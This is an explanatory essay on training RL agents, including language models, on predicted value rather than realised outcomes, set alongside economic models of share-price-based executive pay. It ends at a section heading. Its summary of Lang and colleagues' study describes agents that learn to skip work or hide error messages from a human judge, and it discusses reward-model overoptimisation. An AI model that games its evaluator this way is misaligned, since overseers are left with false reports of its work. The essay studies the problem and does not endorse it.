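# Training agents on predicted future value instead of realised outcomes

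## What it means to reward an agent on a prediction

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. The reward may measure what the actions brought about, or it may be a forecast, from a trained model or a human judge, of what they will bring about. Companies face the same choice when they pay executives. A bonus can depend on profits already earned or on the share price, which is investors' current forecast of future profits. Economists who study executive pay and researchers who train AI systems therefore both ask whether an agent rewarded on a forecast learns to raise the forecast rather than the value it predicts.

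Suppose a manager can approve one of two projects. Project A raises the company's true value by 5. True value here means the expected long-run outcome given everything the manager has done, whether or not anyone can see it. Investors judge A correctly, so the share price also rises by 5. Project B raises true value by 2 and the share price by 8. A manager with a stake in the eventual profits picks A, but one who will sell shares next month picks B. Now suppose a neural network that writes software replaces the manager, and a second network's prediction of how well the software will turn out replaces the share price. With the same numbers, training the first network on that prediction pushes it towards B.

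The share price and the score are both predictions of true value, made before anyone knows the outcome. An action inflates the prediction when it raises the prediction by more than it raises true value, so B inflates it by 6 and A does not inflate it. The realised outcome can differ from both the prediction and true value, since a good project can fail through bad luck.

### From a return to a change in behaviour

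The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. In a language model the policy is the model itself, and each action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Developers of language models usually set it to 1.

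Two kinds of learned function can supply an estimate. A critic, or value function, predicts the total future reward from a given state under the current policy. A reward model scores behaviour in place of a direct measurement or a human judgement, usually after training on pairs of answers that people have ranked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that a reward model scores a whole answer, while a critic estimates the reward remaining from a given point. A critic also learns from the policy's own recent runs, so its training targets change as the policy changes.

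Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most of this training, use the return in a plain way. The policy acts, and the algorithm records each action with the return that followed. It works out which small change to the network's parameters would have made that action more likely, and then steps in that direction by an amount that depends on how good the result was. As a formula,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

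Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The gradient gives the direction of the update, and $\Psi$ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If the policy picks project A over project B with probability $p$, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A, the average push towards A is $p(1-p)(\Psi_A - \Psi_B)$. With the true values as $\Psi$, the bracket is $5-2=+3$. With the estimates, it is $5-8=-3$, so the push is equally strong but towards B.

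### Four places where an estimate can enter

**As a baseline.** Returns are noisy, so most algorithms subtract the critic's prediction for the state the agent was in before it acted. What remains is an estimate of the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour:

$$\hat A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

The critic has no chance here to favour B, because the algorithm takes the same $V(s_t)$ off both projects. If the critic says 4, A scores $+1$ and B scores $-2$. If it absurdly says 100, they score $-95$ and $-98$, and A is still ahead by 3. In general, for any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action,

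$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the agent's possible actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this more generally, for baselines that depend on any state or action before the action being evaluated. The agent also gains nothing by raising the critic's prediction for a later state, because that prediction does not appear in the formula for the earlier action. A bad baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier but does not, on average, reward the agent for inflating the critic's predictions.

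**By bootstrapping.** The algorithm can also use the critic in place of the part of the return it has not yet observed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The critic now appears twice. The subtracted term is still a baseline, but $V(s_{t+1})$ rates the state the action led to, so the action can affect it. If neither project gives an immediate reward, B scores higher because the critic rates it 8 and the other project 5. Schulman and colleagues showed that this one-step estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the critic is exactly right.

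Training episodes often stop before the outcome is known, and a prediction can then serve as the final reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends adding the critic's prediction for the last state to the return measured so far, unless the time limit is part of the task. Without this addition, a simulated hopping robot with the clock among its inputs learned to throw itself forward and fall just as time ran out, which gains distance only if nothing comes afterwards. With the predicted value added, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes code for these calculations, follows the same convention by giving a natural ending a continuation value of zero and a cut-off ending a supplied value. The danger is that the episode contains no later measurement to check the prediction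 against, so an action just before the cutoff that raises the last state's predicted value is rewarded for the full increase.

Developers can choose not to reward a truncated answer on an estimate of how it would have turned out. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes giving zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit. About 40 per cent of answers did so at the start of one run. This penalises some answers that were on track to be correct, so the developers also tried leaving truncated answers out of the update.

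The prediction can be the whole reward, as in a share-price bonus or in reinforcement learning from human feedback when a reward model scores the finished answer and nobody measures anything else. Such training may still use a critic as a baseline, but the critic predicts the reward model's score, so subtracting its prediction doesn't correct any of the reward model's errors.

### The dial between measured and predicted return

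Most algorithms with a critic do not choose outright between measuring and bootstrapping. They use generalised advantage estimation, the method Schulman and colleagues introduced under that name, which adds up the one-step errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one measured reward and the critic predicts the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so these predictions cancel and leave the measured return minus a baseline, which is unbiased however wrong the critic is. For values in between, with $\gamma = 1$, the prediction for the next state is added at full weight and subtracted at weight $\lambda$, so the action is still credited with a fraction $1-\lambda$ of any inflation it caused in that prediction.

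Suppose the outcome of each project arrives one step after the critic has rated it. A's lead over B is then $3\lambda - 3(1-\lambda) = 6\lambda - 3$, so the policy learns to prefer A only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Longer tasks need a higher $\lambda$ if the critic goes on overrating B until the end. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight on the fully measured return as $\lambda^{D-1}$, where $D$ is the number of steps remaining. The policy learns to prefer A only if this weight is above one half. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it falls below that with 15 steps remaining, and at 0.99 with 70. Language models write answers of thousands of tokens, so even at 0.99, which looks close to full measurement, the early tokens are trained almost entirely on the critic's ratings.

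*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports this problem in a small model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. With the paper's preferred update rule, training was stable at $\lambda = 1$ and unstable at 0.99. It became stable when the critic's predictions were limited to the range of possible rewards, and improved further when the critic was trained on final results rather than on its own earlier predictions. The experiment shows that critic errors affected the policy, but not that the policy learned to exploit them. Both groups now set $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length of the answer. This keeps the measured outcome's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

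### Three routes to inflation

B's estimate may be 8 only by accident. Every estimator makes errors, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the pick is the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced numbers that were much too low. The disappointment grows with the number of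 options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about twice the standard deviation for 30 options of equal value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines the same bias in randomised experiments, where the measured effect of the winning treatment tends to overstate its later effect.

The optimiser's curse can arise even when the agent is not trying to exploit the estimator and knows nothing about it, because training that keeps reinforcing whatever scored well selects from a very large number of options. The loss of true value can be mild, since options with high estimates are often good anyway. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each estimate as evidence and moves it towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates.

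An agent can also sacrifice something the estimator does not observe. A manager who postpones maintenance raises this year's profit, and investors see the profit but not the worn machinery. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a small software example. An agent has to install two packages, and a simulated human judge sees only the log. One package logs nothing when it installs correctly, so a missing entry can mean either that the agent installed it or that it never tried. When the judge believed with 90 per cent probability that a missing entry meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation.

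Persuasion instead changes the evidence the judge sees. In a companion case, the agent can attempt a risky installation and hide any error messages from the judge. The agent learned to hide the errors even though the judge gave even odds that a silent log concealed a failure. Persuasion can also be truthful. When the judge distrusted silent logs, the agent turned on verbose logging, which proved that it had done the work but gave the judge a lot of unwanted output. Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful proof "overjustification". Both count as inflation in the sense used here because they raise the estimate while lowering true value, even though overjustification leaves the judge better informed.

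They also proved that, when the judge's view is a fixed function of what happened, a policy that is best in the judge's eyes but not in truth must show at least one of these two faults. The comparison is with a policy that is best in truth but not in the judge's eyes. Judged value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises judged value and lowers true value, so the overestimate must grow, the underestimate must shrink, or both. Judged value equals true value if the judge knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, a case they describe as unrealistic.

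AI safety researchers often discuss all three routes under Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, including a "regressional" kind that covers the optimiser's curse and an "adversarial" kind that covers persuasion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserved the adversarial kind for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and excluded it from the analysis because the models of the time were too weak to do this. The two kinds need different remedies, because shrinking noisy estimates helps with errors due to luck but does little about an agent that selects what the estimator sees.

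### Why anyone pays on a prediction

Outcomes come late. A factory takes years to show a profit, and even a language model's training can stall while the model finishes a long answer. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes updating the policy every 8,000 tokens on answers of up to 24,000, using the critic's prediction of value in place of the unwritten part. The critic learned only from finished answers. On competition mathematics, this method matched the results of ordinary training in 60 per cent less time.

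Outcomes are also noisy, because the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of all the others. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that methods with a critic generally performed better when each update drew on few attempts. Methods without one often caught up as the number of attempts grew, but needed more attempts to do so on longer tasks. More data averages out the noise but doesn't remove the critic's bias, which is why Schulman and colleagues considered bias more pernicious. Some outcomes are also too expensive or dangerous to wait for, such as an explosion at a chemical plant whose controller is being trained.

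One view is that agents rewarded on a prediction will inflate it even when nobody is fooled, as managers do in the economist Jeremy Stein's model of the stock market. Another is that an accurate market price or critic discourages this, because it falls as soon as the agent sacrifices future value, and because the rewards in some schemes, such as potential-based shaping, cancel out over a complete episode. Some AI safety researchers hold that predictions are safer to reward than outcomes, because an overseer who judges a plan in advance need not reward a good-looking result that came about in a bad way. Their opponents want feedback to wait for real or simulated outcomes, because a judge who has seen the consequences is harder to mislead about them.

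## The view that agents inflate the prediction even when nobody is fooled

In the model in Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers keep inflating earnings at a real cost to the company, even though investors know exactly how much managers inflate them and the share price is right on average. The economist Michael Jensen had inferred that managers who care about the share price have no reason to sacrifice their company's future for it, because investors know that managers would like a higher price and can allow for whatever they do to raise it. Stein accepted that investors make this allowance but rejected Jensen's inference.

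### Earnings borrowed from next year

A company's natural earnings are what it would report if its managers never sacrificed the future. They have a permanent part $z_t$ and a transitory part $v_t$:

$$e^n_t = z_t + v_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + u_t$$

Each year a random shock $u_t$ changes the permanent part of earnings, and that change persists. The transitory part lasts only a year. Higher earnings might come from customers who will stay for a decade or from one large order that will never recur, and the manager cannot tell which any better than investors can.

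The manager does control $b_t$, an amount of income moved from next year into this one. The earnings that investors see are

$$e_t = e^n_t + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

where $c(b_{t-1})$ is what the company loses this year because of last year's borrowing. This borrowing involves no bank. The manager turns down an investment, or sells an asset too early, and the company has more income now and less later. If shareholders require a return of $r$, the first investment to go is one that earns barely more than $r$, so giving it up costs almost nothing in present value. The next ones earn more. In symbols, $c'(0) = 1 + r$ and $c'$ rises with $b$, so the company is worth most when $b = 0$.

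Investors cannot see $b_t$. Stein had in mind investments whose cuts are harder to notice than a cancelled factory. A company might spend more on client service for a few years to build loyalty, and its accounts would mix the cost with ordinary operating expenses. Or it might keep prices low to attract customers who will later find it inconvenient to switch. A manager who wants profit now raises those prices, and investors see a higher profit margin.

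### What one good year does to the share price

Suppose investors expect the manager to borrow the same amount $b$ every year. They can work back to natural earnings by adding $c(b) - b$ to the reported figure. They then forecast future earnings from a weighted average of past natural earnings, in which the latest year has the weight

$$\alpha_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{k^2}{4} + k} - \tfrac{k}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

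Here $k$ is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones. When $k$ is close to zero, a good year is mostly luck and investors largely ignore it. When $k$ is large, $\alpha_0$ approaches 1 and they treat this year's earnings as the best guide to every later year.

If $r = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, then $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, so one extra unit of earnings this year raises the forecast for each later year by half a unit. Half a unit a year for ever, discounted at 10 per cent, is worth 5, so the share price rises by $\alpha_0 / r = 5$. It rises by the same amount if the extra unit was borrowed, because investors cannot tell the difference.

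### The manager's choice

The company pays out its earnings each year as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at the market price $P_t$ and keeps the rest. Per share, the manager maximises

$$U_t = e_t + \pi P_t + (1-\pi)\,\frac{e_{t+1}}{1+r}$$

Later earnings drop out because today's borrowing does not affect them. The fraction $\pi$ can describe a planned sale, but Stein also reads it as the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell, or as the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares.

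When choosing $b_t$, the manager takes investors' expectations as given. One more unit of borrowing adds 1 to the dividend and $\alpha_0/r$ to the share price, and takes $c'(b)$ from next year's earnings. At the best choice the gains and losses balance:

$$1 + \pi\,\frac{\alpha_0}{r} - (1-\pi)\,\frac{c'(b)}{1+r} = 0$$

and rearranging gives Stein's result,

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left[1 + \frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right]$$

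A manager who sells nothing ($\pi = 0$) stops at $c'(b) = 1 + r$, the efficient level. One who sells a fifth of their shares, with the other numbers as above, stops at

$$c'(b) = \frac{1.1}{0.8}\,(1 + 1) = 2.75$$

The last unit borrowed costs the company 2.75 next year, whereas an efficient manager would give up at most 1.1 for it. The manager therefore turns down hidden investments with returns of up to 175 per cent, although shareholders would be content with 10 per cent.

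The total damage depends on the cost function. With $c(b) = 1.1b + 0.5b^2$, marginal cost is $1.1 + b$, so the manager borrows $b = 1.65$ every year. The company gains 1.65 now and loses $c(1.65) = 3.18$ the next year, which is worth 2.89 today. Each year's borrowing therefore loses the company 1.24 in present value.

Investors expect the manager to borrow 1.65 each year, and the manager does, so their forecasts are right on average. Reported earnings are lower than they would be without any borrowing, because each year's borrowing adds 1.65 while repaying the previous year's takes away 3.18. Investors correctly add back the difference of 1.53 when they work out natural earnings. The share price is about 15 lower than that of an identical company whose manager never borrows and is known not to.

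### Why the manager cannot stop

Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if both had held back. The table uses the same numbers for a single year in which the manager borrows either 1.65 or nothing. It gives the manager's payoff per share, relative to the case where the manager borrows nothing and investors expect no borrowing.

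| | Investors expect no borrowing | Investors expect 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager borrows nothing** | 0 | −2.23 |
| **Manager borrows 1.65** | +0.99 | −1.24 |

If investors are trusting, the manager gains by borrowing. The company loses 1.24, but the people who buy the manager's shares overpay by 2.23, which leaves the manager 0.99 ahead. Investors who kept making that mistake would keep losing money, so they come to expect the borrowing. The overpayment then disappears and the manager bears the whole loss of 1.24.

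Honesty now leaves the manager even worse off. If the manager borrows nothing, investors who expect 1.65 of borrowing underestimate natural earnings by 1.65 and also expect a repayment next year that won't happen. This makes the price 11.14 too low, and a manager selling a fifth of their shares loses 2.23.

The manager does better by 0.99 from borrowing in either column. Investors' allowance for inflation depends on what they expect, not on what this manager does this year, so it cancels when we compare borrowing with not borrowing, just as a baseline does in policy-gradient training. The allowance makes the price accurate but doesn't change the incentive to borrow, so an efficient market can coexist with wasteful managers.

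A promise not to borrow would help everyone if investors could check it, but they cannot. Stein concedes that the manager in the model behaves oddly, selling some shares each year as if they will hold the rest forever, then selling again the next year. Stein suggests reading the model as a succession of managers, and says the main result does not depend on this simplification.

### More informative earnings are more worth inflating

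The loss grows quickly with the fraction sold. At $\pi = 0.1$ the manager in the example borrows 0.73 and the company loses 0.24 a year. At 0.2 it loses 1.24, and at 0.4 it loses 8.80. Most of the loss comes from the forecast. If investors ignored current earnings ($\alpha_0 = 0$), a manager selling a fifth of their shares would still borrow a little, because someone else would bear part of next year's cost, but the company would lose only 0.03 a year. If investors relied on current earnings completely ($\alpha_0 = 1$), it would lose 4.16.

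Better information can therefore increase the distortion. When earnings are less noisy, they are a better guide to the future, so investors respond to them more strongly and the manager gains more by distorting them. For the same reason, Stein expected little distortion in young biotechnology companies, because their value depends on products that do not exist yet and investors learn almost nothing from this year's losses. A money manager told him that the joke about such companies was that current earnings were not a worry until they turned positive.

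This affects how companies should organise themselves. Suppose a mature manufacturer buys a biotechnology company. Investors extrapolate from the manufacturer's earnings, and its managers can now improve those earnings in the combined accounts by cutting the research budget. The merger might leave the research unit with less to spend, even if it provides a steady source of cash.

Stein illustrates the point with Analog Devices, an American semiconductor company that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put over $28 million into more than a dozen ventures, whose running losses did not appear in Analog's reported earnings. In 1985 a change in accounting standards made Analog include them. Its investment through the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987. The timing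 fits the model, though Stein calls the case only suggestive. It is a single company, and its in-house research kept growing as a share of sales even though that also reduced earnings.

The model also implies that the distortion is hard to detect. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and Jensen took this as a sign that managers do not cut investment to please the market. Stein replied that prices should rise even if managers do cut it. News that a manager has accepted a project is better if the manager requires a return of at least 175 per cent than if the manager accepts anything above 10 per cent. Company accounts do not settle the matter either, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the spending that is easiest to measure, such as plant and equipment.

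### Signal jamming can also produce useful work

Economists call this signal jamming. The agent distorts a signal that others use to infer value, even though those others expect the distortion. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied the term to an established company facing a new competitor. The newcomer does not know how profitable it will be, so it infers this from its current profit when deciding whether to stay. The established company preys on the newcomer to interfere with that inference.

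The version closest to Stein's is an earlier one, in Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first appeared in 1982. It describes a manager whose talent nobody knows, including the manager. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only output, and each year they pay what they expect the manager to produce. Extra effort makes the manager look more talented. Employers expect the effort and subtract it, so they are not fooled, but a manager who slackens looks less talented than they are, a situation Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

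In this case the hidden action is worth something. Without the concern for reputation the manager would do no work at all, since the pay is settled in advance. When talent changes over time, Holmstrom shows that the manager works until

$$g'(a) = \frac{\beta(1-\mu)}{1-\beta\mu}$$

where $g'(a)$ is the cost to the manager of one more unit of output, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $\mu$ is the weight that employers keep on their earlier opinion, equal to $1 - \alpha_0$ in Stein's notation. The efficient level is 1. With the 10 per cent discount rate and the $\alpha_0$ of 0.5 used above, the formula gives 0.83. Pay based purely on a prediction therefore produces most of the effort that would be worthwhile.

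The managers in Stein's and Holmstrom's models have nearly the same incentive, which is to raise a number that other people extrapolate from. Holmstrom's manager can raise it only by producing more, while Stein's can raise it by sacrificing some of next year's earnings. Whether paying agents on a prediction does harm therefore depends on the easiest way to raise the number behind it. Holmstrom also found that career concerns need not give the right amount of effort even when effort is useful. If output is talent multiplied by effort, managers work too hard when employers think they are talented and not hard enough when employers think they are untalented.

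### Early results and a young manager's reputation

In Stein's model, managers cut investments that investors cannot see. In other models, agents still care about what people believe today, but what is hidden changes, and the distortion takes a different form.

Narayanan (1985) assumes that the manager has private information about their decisions, in that shareholders see the profits but not the alternatives the manager turned down. Suppose one project would bring in 10 this year and another would bring in 20 in four years. The slow project is better for shareholders at any ordinary interest rate. But the quick project would improve the manager's reputation this year, and so raise their wages in the years before the slow project would bring in anything. The manager may therefore choose the quick one.

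The model predicts that the temptation is weaker for managers who are experienced, have long contracts or work in riskier companies. Holmstrom's account of learning helps to explain the effect of experience. When talent is fixed, each new result counts for less because employers already have more evidence. If what they know at the outset is worth as much as one year's results, the first year's results get a weight of one half in their opinion and the tenth year's get one eleventh. A manager with nine years of results therefore gains little by inflating the tenth. Risk also weakens the temptation, because a noisy result is weaker evidence of talent, and a long contract does so by delaying when a better reputation can raise the wage.

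### Visible investment of unknown quality

Managers under pressure from the share price can also invest too much. *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) finds that managers invest too little in a long-run project when investors cannot see how much the company invests in it, as in Stein's model. They invest too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive the project is.

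The reason is that companies with better projects have more reason to invest, so investors take a large investment as a sign of a good project. A small example shows how far this can go. Let an investment of $I$ be worth $\theta I - I^2/2$, where only the manager knows the project's productivity $\theta$. The best choice is $I = \theta$. A manager whose pay depends for a fraction $\pi$ on the share price, and otherwise on true value, has to choose an amount knowing that investors will infer $\theta$ from it. If productivity can be anything from zero upwards, there is an equilibrium in which every manager invests

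$$I = (1+\pi)\,\theta$$

and investors read productivity correctly by dividing what they see by $1 + \pi$.

With $\theta = 10$ and $\pi = 0.2$, the manager invests 12 and the project is worth 48. Investing 10 would make it worth 50, but investors would infer that the project's productivity was 8.3 and price it at 33, and the manager's payoff would fall from 48 to 46.7. So the manager again overinvests, and investors, who expect this, again price the project exactly right.

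This is signalling rather than signal jamming, because the manager starts out knowing something about value that investors do not. Stein thought signalling might do somewhat less harm, since investors at least learn which companies are good. The signal can also be a cut in investment. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models a company that suffers a setback when only its manager knows whether the damage will last. Managers who know the damage is temporary underinvest to boost earnings, which shows investors that the company is strong. An outsider who took every such cut as a sign of weakness or desperation would mistake these strong companies for weak ones.

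The form of pay also affects whether managers invest too little or too much in the long term. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, finds that managers paid only in cash invest too little and those paid only in shares invest too much. A mixture of cash and restricted shares, which the manager cannot sell straight away, can lead to efficient investment. A designer who assumes that agents always favour the short term could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

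### Choosing what the market already favours

Investors may also have an opinion about what the company should do. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, Brandenburger and Polak (1996) show that a manager who has better information than investors, but cares about the current share price, may still make the choice investors favour.

Suppose a company must enter one of two markets, A or B. One will bring a profit of 1 and the other nothing. Investors think there is a 70 per cent chance that A is the profitable one. The manager has a private report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever market is better. The manager's best policy is to follow the report.

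If investors believed that the manager followed the report, they would infer from a choice of A that the report matched their own view, and they would value the company at 0.90. If the manager chose B, they would infer that the report contradicted their view. They would trust the report enough to change their minds, but would still put the chance of success at only 0.63. A manager paid on the share price would therefore choose A whatever the report said. Investors realise this, learn nothing from the choice and value the company at 0.70. The price is accurate again, but the manager has ignored the better information in the report, and using it would have made the company worth 0.80 on average.

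The manager inflates the estimate by picking the option that investors were already inclined to rate highly, without needing to cut or hide an investment. This could happen with any judge who has strong prior opinions. Making the agent better informed does not solve the problem, because the agent has a reason to ignore its information.

Brandenburger and Polak show that investors' prejudices can still prevail when any number of companies, each with its own information, face a similar decision. They also find that maximising the share price uses information strictly less efficiently than herding, in which companies that care only about profit copy earlier ones. In the example, later companies could learn from the first company's choice if it acted for profit, because it would follow its own report, but not if it acted for its share price, because it would choose A regardless.

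The example differs from Stein's model when part of the manager's pay depends on the outcome. Stein's manager can borrow slightly more or slightly less, so any sale of shares causes some distortion. In the example, the manager has to switch markets completely. If less than about 49 per cent of the pay depends on the share price and the rest on the eventual profit, a manager whose report favours B does better by choosing B, and the company can use the report in full.

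### What the argument needs

None of these models depends on foolish investors, and in each worked example investors interpret the manager's behaviour correctly and pay a fair price. The argument doesn't depend on dishonest managers either. Stein's manager can publish accurate accounts and break no rule. Spending less on client service is an ordinary business decision, and the manager knows no more than anyone else about whether a good year will last. The manager need not even want the company to be overvalued, since the threat of it being undervalued after an honest year is enough of a motive.

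The argument holds only if some of the reward arrives before the outcome. Selling shares is one example. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2017), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study the general case of an agent whose payoff rises with both the outcome and an observer's expectation of it. A policy trained on a predicted score is in a similar position.

The argument also requires something to be hidden. In Stein's model it is an action, and in the models of Bebchuk and Stole and of Brandenburger and Polak it is what the manager knows. If nothing is hidden and the price is accurate, selling early does no harm. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) considers shareholders who choose an investment that everyone can see and then sell part of the company. If the price equals expected dividends given the available information, they choose the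 efficient amount however much they plan to sell. If trading makes the price overreact to news, they invest too much in projects with a large possible gain and too little in those with a large possible loss. That distortion comes from errors in the price, which Stein's argument does not require.

Stein's own example gives the same answer once investors can see the borrowing. They no longer mistake it for natural earnings, so the share price falls at once by the present value of next year's bill. The manager who sells a fifth of their shares bears a fifth of the bill through the lower price and the rest through the shares they keep. Borrowing one more unit brings in 1 and costs the manager $c'(b)/1.1$, so the manager stops at $c'(b) = 1.1$, which means borrowing nothing.

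## The view that an accurate price or critic keeps the agent honest

Stein's managers gain from borrowing because nobody outside the company can see them do it. When investors can see and understand a decision, a good long-run choice can raise the share price soon enough to benefit even a manager who will sell next month. In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein describe a manufacturer that announces a $100 million plant modernisation. The savings begin in two years and have a present value of $300 million. If investors understand the plan, the company's market value rises by $200 million at once, and a shareholder who sells that afternoon gets part of the gain. If the manager then cancels the plan to protect this year's profit, the company loses that $200 million of market value just as quickly.

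Economists have used this argument to defend share prices as a source of incentives. Reinforcement learning researchers have a related result that doesn't require scores to be accurate. People who design markets try to make forecasts accurate by having forecasters lose money when they are wrong.

### Jensen's case for the share price

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen distinguished the complaint that managers are short-sighted from the complaint that investors are, which critics of the stock market tended to conflate. Jensen thought some managers were short-sighted, either because they held few shares and had bonuses that depended on accounting profits, or because they misunderstood what moves a share price. That diagnosis suggests giving managers more shares. It conflicts with Stein's model less than it seems to, because Stein's manager does harm only by selling shares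 early and behaves efficiently when holding all of them.

Jensen saw no evidence that investors were short-sighted. They pay far more per dollar of current profit for some companies than for others, which would make no sense if they looked only at current profit, and they buy shares in new companies with almost no profit. Jensen also cited a study of 324 companies by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Companies that spent heavily on research were no more likely than others to become takeover targets, and share prices rose when companies announced increases in research spending.

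A low share price also attracts buyers. Someone who believes that a company would be worth more under different managers can buy it and replace them, and Jensen thought this threat kept managers from wasting money. In Stein's model the same threat does harm, because it gives managers a reason to inflate the price. Stein points out that the accounts may not show who is right. After investors buy a company with borrowed money, it tends to cut both costs and investment. Jensen's followers can read these cuts and the higher profit margins as an end to waste, but margins would also rise at a company that stopped charging low prices to win customers.

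### What happens to the price when a company invests

McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, collected 658 announcements of company-wide investment budgets from 1975 to 1981. They classed each budget as an increase or a decrease from the previous one and measured the return on the company's shares over two days. When industrial companies announced increases, their shares returned 1.21 per cent on average, compared with 0.19 per cent over an ordinary two days. When they announced cuts, their shares lost 1.52 per cent on average. The pattern remained when the sample excluded companies that had released other news on the same day.

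The exceptions also fit the idea that investors were judging future profits. Regulators set public utilities' prices so that new investment earns only about what shareholders require, and utility shares barely moved in either direction. When oil companies announced bigger budgets for exploration and development, their shares fell by 0.55 per cent. Jensen thought the oil industry already had too much capacity.

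Stein replies that managers who demand too high a return announce only very good projects. Suppose a company's potential projects have returns spread evenly between zero and 300 per cent. An efficient manager accepts every project that returns more than 10 per cent, so the accepted projects return 155 per cent on average. The manager in the earlier example, who requires 175 per cent, accepts projects that return 237.5 per cent on average. The second manager's announcements are better news, even though that manager has turned down 57 per cent of the projects worth accepting.

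Stein's reply shows that the price rise could occur even if managers underinvest, but not that they do. McConnell and Muscarella's data could not have shown whether managers underinvest, because much of the spending was on plant and equipment, which the managers in Stein's model have little reason to cut.

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, test this more directly. They selected companies whose earnings before research spending had fallen by an amount that a cut in research could make up. Some cut research and matched the previous year's earnings, while others kept spending and fell short. In the five days around the results, shares in the companies that cut did worse than shares in those that kept spending, even though the cutters' reported earnings looked better. The chief executives of the companies that cut also received larger earnings-based bonuses,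 which supports Jensen's suspicion that accounting targets cause the myopia.

The market's reaction was clear only at companies with sophisticated investors, so the discipline depends on who the investors are and what they can see. A research budget is easier to see than spending on client service. Froot and colleagues infer that managers usually know more than shareholders from how American share prices responded to two kinds of announcement. Prices fell by about 3 per cent when companies announced new share issues and rose by about as much when they announced buybacks, although neither decision by itself changes what the business earns.

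Froot and colleagues regard maximising the share price, at any horizon, as better than much of what managers might otherwise do, such as empire building. They expect it to cause underinvestment only if managers care about the current price, investors cannot tell useful spending from waste, and the price responds to the profits that the spending reduces.

### How accurate the price has to be

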